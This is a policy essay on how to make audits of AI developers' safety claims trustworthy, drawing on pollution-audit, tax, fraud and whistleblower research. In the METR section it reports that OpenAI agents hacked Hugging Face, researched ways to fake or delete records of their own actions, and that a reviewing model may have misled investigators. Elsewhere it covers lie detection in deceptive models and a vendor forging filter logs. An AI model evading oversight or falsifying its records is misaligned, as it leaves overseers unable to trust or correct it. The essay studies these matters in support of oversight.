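Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory picked the firm, negotiated the fee and paid it. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

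*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit results unreliable. One warning sign was that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had therefore probably not taken all the readings.

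The economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the economists picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

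Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues say auditors under the old system reported 7 percent of factories as over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent were, so the auditors reported at most about one violation in eight.

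Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

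The experiment can't show which part of the new system had the most effect, because the factories got all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the new system had no comparison group without it that year. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Re-checks alone are weak if a lenient auditor still wins more business, and a factory can undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe unless someone re-checks the audits.

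### How far does this carry over to AI?

The Illinois audit law and the White House accord both let AI developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat once let industrial plants choose their pollution auditors. Illinois forbids linking the auditor's fee to the result, which stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

A random re-check would be harder to organise for AI because only six companies signed the accord, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and about 40 audit firms. If each company had one audit a year, an overseer re-checking a fifth of them would repeat only about one. The overseer would do better to repeat a small part of every audit.

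Re-checks also work only when both teams can measure the same definite thing. Two teams can sample the same chimney with the same instruments, and two AI auditors can rerun the same evaluation or pull the same server logs. But honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a vague safety framework, and paying them for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the second team will think.

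Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The effect is probably a different size in AI, but auditors there face the same conflict of interest.

### The Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's security measures exist and work. Business customers often want to see one before they buy software. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, says its service uses AI to get companies through SOC 2 audits in days instead of months.

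In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. An anonymous employee of one client then investigated with people from other clients. The resulting post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms approved them without a real examination.

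The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. deepdelver searched their text for distinctive sentences and found one about security software in 493 of them and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492. The reports may differ elsewhere, and an auditor can fill in a standard form and still check each client properly, so shared wording doesn't prove fraud.

The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were of the type that covers how well controls worked over a period of time. All 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test one control because no significant changes had occurred in key people or their roles. Suppose each company had only a 2 percent chance of such a change during the period. The chance that none of them had one would be

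0.98^259 ≈ 0.5%

All 259 also stated, in a sentence missing the same word, that the client had no security incidents. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems.

In an email that deepdelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed human error for the exposed spreadsheet but called the claims about the reports false and assured clients that their reports were valid. Kaushik described the leaked documents as drafts. An auditor could have tested the controls and corrected a draft before signing it, but deepdelver alleges that the auditors did not. An investigator could settle the point by comparing the signed reports with the drafts and asking the auditors for their working papers.

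The case against Delve is therefore unproven. The accuser is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer, but also makes the damaging admission that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate. The accuser says Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales call and included a second certification and a 200-hour security test at no extra charge. As in Gujarat, a price that seems too low for the work can be a reason to ask whether anyone did it.

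A customer who read one of these reports would have had little reason to suspect it. The pattern became visible only when someone could compare hundreds of reports, which clients normally keep confidential. An overseer with access to every auditor's reports could run the same text search routinely.

### What each level of audit takes on trust

Even an honest auditor can find only what the company's access terms allow. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, sorts audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they give. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust.

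| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, selected documents, some interviews | Most of what the company says | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
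| AAL-3 | Years; all models and training data, internal safety communications, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also the chips and buildings, with several separate audit teams | That long-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

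A vendor that promised to screen "all traffic" for requests about biological weapons could switch the filter off for one product and forge logs to hide this. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy, test the version that the vendor provides and probably find nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would examine a sample of logs. This would expose a careless vendor but not a good forgery, and the sample might not include that product.

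At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor the service continuously, so the vendor would have to corrupt the monitoring too. At AAL-4, the auditor would also check the monitoring, using logs that reveal tampering and chips that sign a record of what they ran. The auditor would take some chips apart to look for modifications and inspect buildings without warning. Insiders could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power.

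At every level below AAL-4, a dishonest company can exploit one of the auditor's assumptions, so only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even AAL-4 offers no absolute guarantee.

They judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they called both dates uncertain.

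The higher levels depend on techniques that don't yet work at the scale of a frontier company. To rule out hidden training runs, auditors must account for all of a developer's computing power, which is technically difficult. They would also need proof of which data produced which model, and the published tests of the scheme described earlier used GPT-2. Sealed hardware that protects both the auditor's tests and the company's model has been tried with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The access required is also an organisational obstacle, since an AAL-3 auditor could examine any decision and read internal safety communications for years.

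Because a change to the model or its filters can make even a sound audit misleading within days, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding list the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. (Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could gain work from such a system.)

### How much access is enough?

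Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies usually resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps an auditor compared with data (the number of queries or answers the auditor can study) and computing power. They built small neural networks to act as the auditor and measured computing power by the size of those networks.

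The auditor's access ranged from black-box, which shows only the model's inputs and outputs, towards white-box, which also shows its internal activity. A neural network processes its input in successive layers, and the researchers revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

For the first task, the auditor estimated the fairness of 1,650 small classifiers, simple models that answer yes or no. The quantity to estimate was

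fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for the larger auditing networks. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate well by collecting enough outputs.

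The second task is closer to catching a false attestation. A dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to a different one. The researchers chose the substitute so that it reversed the answer while keeping the model's confidence about the same. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, regardless of its data or computing power. Also seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

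Internal access was decisive, but it did not make the auditor reliable. With that access, the auditor's average AUC was about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect, which is much too low to support an accusation based on a single response.

This test also used 1,500 small classifiers that each took only five numbers as input. A yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing about which question was answered, but a chatbot's reply to the wrong question would often be obvious, so access to internals may matter less for chatbots. The simulated auditor also had an advantage over real ones, because it trained on about 1,050 similar models for which the researchers had labelled every response as honest or manipulated.

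The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor had to tell whether a model was lying about a statement after being instructed to deceive. Access to one internal layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With one layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98.

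The auditor did much worse on kinds of lies missing from its training data. With full access and the most data, its average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing an answer they would not normally give, two of the detectors performed at about chance, and more internal access made detection worse. The auditor had probably learned the signs of one kind of lie rather than of lying in general.

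| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating fairness | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Detecting swapped responses | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting familiar kinds of lies | First layer adds 0.13 to AUC | Adds 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Adds at most 0.035 |

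Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals might offer an auditor many more queries instead, which would suit a fairness audit but not one meant to detect swapped answers. The study leaves out documents, logs and interviews, which matter more for a claim such as "our staff monitor every test".

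### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what access outsiders can get after a serious incident. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about which models had taken part, how the agents had behaved and why. The period was June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report.

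METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It had recently set out what a full investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI gave it much less access than that.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
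| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90 percent of activity on the agents' main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for the causes | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the investigation went on. It had planned a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search, some of which were also in the first set.

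The investigators then checked for missing agents by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a useful audit technique because it tests whether the company's selection is complete, but it still depended on OpenAI's copy of the message board.

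The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word for several other facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing from the days before July 7. There was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also used for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

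METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They admit they worried that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions. A Gujarat auditor who hoped for another contract faced a similar pressure, although the investigators' reward was access rather than a fee.

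Commenters on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* disagreed about whether the investigation was independent. One argued that it was not, because OpenAI controlled the terms and could refuse access next time. Another called it limited but much better than having only the company's own account. Both points are fair. The investigators published unflattering findings, including that agents had researched ways to fake or delete records of their own actions, but OpenAI had a say in which questions they could answer.

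METR did not examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, which are the questions that matter most for OpenAI's attestations. Its findings therefore can't settle California's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about containment and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the outside analysis. The outside analysts had not seen that account before publication and did not check its claims, though readers could easily assume they had vouched for it.

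### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what auditors see. Their models and training methods are trade secrets, and their logs contain customers' private information. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can let someone extract training data, train a cheaper imitation or find ways around the safeguards. Deeper access adds the risk that an auditor leaks the model or that someone steals it through the auditor.

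*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes confidentiality agreements, monitored laptops, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, in addition to on-site inspection of documents, which Illinois lets developers require. It also suggests having an AI system summarise documents too sensitive to share, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, and the investigators at OpenAI found such summaries unreliable.

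Secrecy can't justify every restriction on an auditor. A company can redact its training methods to protect them, but limiting which questions the auditor may ask also protects the company from embarrassment. A published list of refused requests would help readers distinguish restrictions that protect secrets from those that prevent embarrassment, without revealing the secrets.

### Who would license the auditors?

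Nearly anyone can currently claim to audit AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. If a law then accepted only accredited auditors, accreditation would work as a licence, and an auditor that lost it would lose its business.

The proposal also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such inspections would address the problem alleged at Delve, where auditors may have signed without doing the work. But inspections alone would still let a developer choose a lenient auditor, which could be a long-established firm, as Arthur Andersen was.

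To reduce that pressure, auditors would disclose their financial ties, earn their income from a range of clients, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. This resembles Gujarat's central fund, but Gujarat also assigned auditors at random, which may have been just as important, and the proposal doesn't require that someone other than the company choose the auditor.

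A licence could also worsen the shortage of competent auditors, because some of the best qualified people have worked for the companies that need auditing, and strict independence rules would exclude them. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of evaluators who work inside companies with extensive access and a larger outside group with more independence but less access. An overseer could use both and have the outside group re-check samples of the insiders' work, but only if the insiders' contracts let them hand over their evidence.

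## What checks and penalties would make a false attestation a bad bet?

Better audits raise the chance that somebody exposes a false attestation, but exposure deters a vendor only if it costs more than the lie earned. In the simplest economic model of deterrence, lying pays when

gain > chance of exposure × penalty

Suppose a vendor can release a model early and earn an extra $100 million by falsely stating that it has finished its safety tests. If the chance of exposure is one in three, about the rate that the Arthur Andersen study estimated for corporate fraud, the penalty must exceed $300 million, including any profit a court takes back, to make honesty the better bet. Returning the $100 million alone would not be enough, because the vendor would keep it two times out of three.

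The table applies some existing penalties to this vendor. The last column gives the chance of exposure above which lying stops paying.

| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at one in three | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's cap, for one violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | No chance is high enough |
| 3% of turnover, if turnover is $2 billion | $60 million | $20 million | No chance is high enough |
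| 3% of turnover, if turnover is $20 billion | $600 million | $200 million | One in six |
| Triple damages under the False Claims Act, if the government lost $100 million | $300 million | $100 million | One in three |

Under the $1 million cap, a vendor certain to be caught would still come out $99 million ahead, unless a court counted the lie as hundreds of violations. A penalty based on a share of turnover works much better against a large company, but a small company with a lot to gain could still find the lie worthwhile.

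### What the formula leaves out

Penalties usually arrive late. Regulators took about seven years to catch Volkswagen. If a company values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today, an expected penalty seven years away would have to be about $627 million to deter it as much as $300 million today (300 ÷ 0.9^7 ≈ 627).

Lost reputation can cost a company more than a fine. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that share prices fell by 20 percent on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure. That figure is probably on the high side, because the cases came from shareholder lawsuits, which lawyers tend to file after a sharp fall in price. Part of the fall also reflects investors learning what the business was really worth, rather than lost reputation.

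Customers can punish a dishonest vendor by leaving, but only if another vendor can meet their needs. Because so few companies build frontier models, a government agency may hesitate to bar one of them from contracts. Strong competition also raises the gain from lying, since an early release can take customers from a rival that finished its tests.

The person who signs an attestation has different incentives from the company. An executive might collect a bonus for an early release and leave years before the company pays a fine. Personal liability would address this, though the HealthSouth trial shows how hard it can be to prove what an executive knew.

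### Random inspection

If an inspector checks each attestation with probability q, and a check always reveals a lie, a vendor that lies n times escapes every check with probability

(1 − q)^n

If inspectors have a 10 percent chance (q) of examining any given lie and recognise every lie they examine, a vendor gets away with one lie 90 percent of the time, with ten lies 35 percent of the time, and with fifty lies about 0.5 percent of the time. If inspectors recognise only half of the lies they examine, the chance of getting away with all ten rises to 60 percent.

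Random checks therefore tend to catch habitual liars but miss a vendor that tells one very profitable lie. At q = 10 percent, the penalty for the $100 million lie would have to exceed $1 billion. Regulators would do better to check the few most valuable claims every time, which is feasible when only a handful of companies make them. A penalty just over $100 million would then be enough if the checks are reliable.

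The penalty can also be smaller if one discovery leads to a full review. Suppose the vendor tells ten lies worth $10 million each. Its chance of being caught at least once is 65 percent, so a penalty of about $154 million for all ten would cancel the $100 million gain.

A regulator can focus its checks on suspicious claims and still estimate how common false claims are, as long as every claim has some known chance of selection. Suppose inspectors check, at random, half of 40 suspicious claims and 5 percent of 400 ordinary ones, which is 20 from each group. They find six false claims in the first group and one in the second. Each of the six represents two claims and the one represents 20, so the estimate is 12 + 20 = 32 false claims out of 440, or 7 percent. Without this weighting, seven false claims out of 40 checked would give 17.5 percent. The estimate is still rough, because finding one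 more false claim among the ordinary ones would raise it to 12 percent.

### What Danish taxpayers did when somebody else reported their income

The best evidence that outside records keep people honest comes from tax research. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

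In Denmark, third parties report some of a taxpayer's income to the tax authority. Employers report wages, for example, and banks report interest. Only the taxpayer reports the rest, such as much of the income from self-employment. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had also reported, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. Audits can miss cash that leaves no trace, so the real gap may be wider.

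The experiment also tested whether the threat of inspection works. In an earlier version of the paper, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) report that people declared substantially more self-reported income after the authority had audited them. Letters warning of a future audit had a similar effect, which was larger when the stated probability of an audit was higher.

Self-employed people may differ from employees in ways that affect their honesty, and a result about Danish workers may not apply to a large AI company. But the result suggests that a regulator could gain a lot by collecting records that an AI vendor doesn't control.

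| Vendor's claim | Outside record | What the record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is too small for the law to cover" | Cloud companies' bills and usage records | Training in the vendor's own data centres |
| "We licensed the news articles we used" | Publishers' licences and receipts | Articles copied without a licence |
| "We screen all traffic" | Business customers' counts of the requests they sent | Use by the vendor's own staff |
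| "Outside experts tested this model" | The testing company's contract and report | Whether customers get the same model |

The cloud bill for a large training run would be hard to hide. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs nearly $140 million. A regulator could also compare the number of requests customers report with the number the vendor's filter examined, much as a tax agency matches a tax return with an employer's report. If customers report ten million requests in a month and the filter examined only 9.5 million, the regulator can ask about the other half million without reading any of them.

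Danish employers and banks report to the tax authority automatically. Cloud companies and publishers would need a similar duty to report, but some would have a conflict of interest. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and several big cloud companies have invested in the AI developers that rent from them.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Many claims leave no outside record, so exposing a false one depends on someone who saw what happened. Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's board or management.

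| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short-sellers | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Auditors had reason to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those that exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15 percent when the fraud came out some other way. But the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

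Of the employees who came forward and gave their names, 82 percent said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made employees more likely to come forward.

Rewards seem to have mattered more. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where fraud often involves government money and a qui tam suit can bring a reward, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap persisted after the economists allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical companies were. Three of the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. A smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care than elsewhere, although critics worry that rewards encourage baseless accusations.

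The 41 percent is only about nine of 22 cases, so the figure is imprecise. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, and nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything.

### What protects an AI worker who speaks up?

In California, any employee of a frontier developer can report a false safety statement to the authorities, because such a statement breaks state law and the state already protects employees who report violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the rules are narrower for dangers that break no law. Only "covered employees", whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report those, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. It is unclear whether "covered employees" means a few safety specialists or a large part of the staff.

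Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

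SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists dropping them among the bill's amendments, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes narrowed who was eligible. The gap is serious because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and run safety evaluations. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

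The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive protects a much wider group than California does, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants. LawAI points out that it also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive doesn't require rewards for whistleblowers.

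The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that senators proposed nearly identical rules in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

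*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), from two advocacy groups, supports the bill but identifies several gaps. The bill covers a developer's contractors but not the staff of an outside testing organisation, who could be the first to notice that a developer had published only its good results. It covers violations of federal law but not state law, so reporting a false statement under SB 53 might not be protected. It protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", and a company could call almost any response appropriate.

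Companies can also use money to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower, but employees who don't know this may stay silent anyway. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy an SEC rule that makes imposing such agreements illegal.

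Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers a reward. A worker at a listed AI company might get one from the SEC for reporting that the company misled investors, and a qui tam suit is possible if federal money is involved. Adding a reward to SB 53 would achieve little by itself, because a whistleblower paid the 15 to 30 percent share used in qui tam suits would receive at most $300,000 of a $1 million fine, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

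Federal action could also weaken existing checks. A draft Senate bill would let Washington block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition argues in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that an override would remove protections for AI whistleblowers. This could happen even if the override left California's employment law alone, because an employee's right to report a false safety statement depends on that statement being illegal, and SB 53 is what makes it illegal.

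### Can penalties backfire?

Heavy penalties could make vendors say less. If a false statement costs $300 million and a vague one costs nothing, vendors will soon replace "we screen all traffic" with "we take appropriate measures". Regulators could respond by asking fixed questions, such as which products the filter covers and what share of requests it examined last month, and by penalising refusals to answer as well as false answers.

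Honest mistakes are a harder problem, because a $300 million penalty regardless of fault would ruin careful vendors along with liars. If a careful vendor publishes 300 claims, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects careful vendors, but it also helps liars who leave no evidence of what they knew. If the state can prove fault in only half of the cases that come to light, the penalty needed to deter the lie worth $100 million doubles to $600 million.

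Large companies can also afford checks more easily. A $1 million audit equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 10 percent for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Exempting small companies from routine audits would help, and the regulator could still check them at random at its own expense.

### Credit for prompt correction

A vendor that discovers an honest error has to decide whether to admit it. The False Claims Act already lets a court reduce triple damages to double if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully, provided no legal action has begun. This isn't enough to persuade a company that expects a one-in-three chance of exposure. If the government lost $10 million, confessing costs $20 million, while the expected cost of silence is a third of $30 million, or $10 million. Leaving aside the penalties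 for each invoice, confessing is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above two in three.

A better discount would charge a vendor that made an honest error only what it had earned from the error. If the vendor finds a fault in its filter after a month and has earned $5 million from the false claim, it would pay $5 million and publish a correction. That is far less than the $100 million expected loss from a one-in-three chance of a $300 million penalty. A deliberate liar should not get the same terms, or vendors could lie and hand back the profit whenever exposure looked likely. The offer should also end once an inspector has selected the claim for checking, or a vendor could wait to see whether anyone would check.
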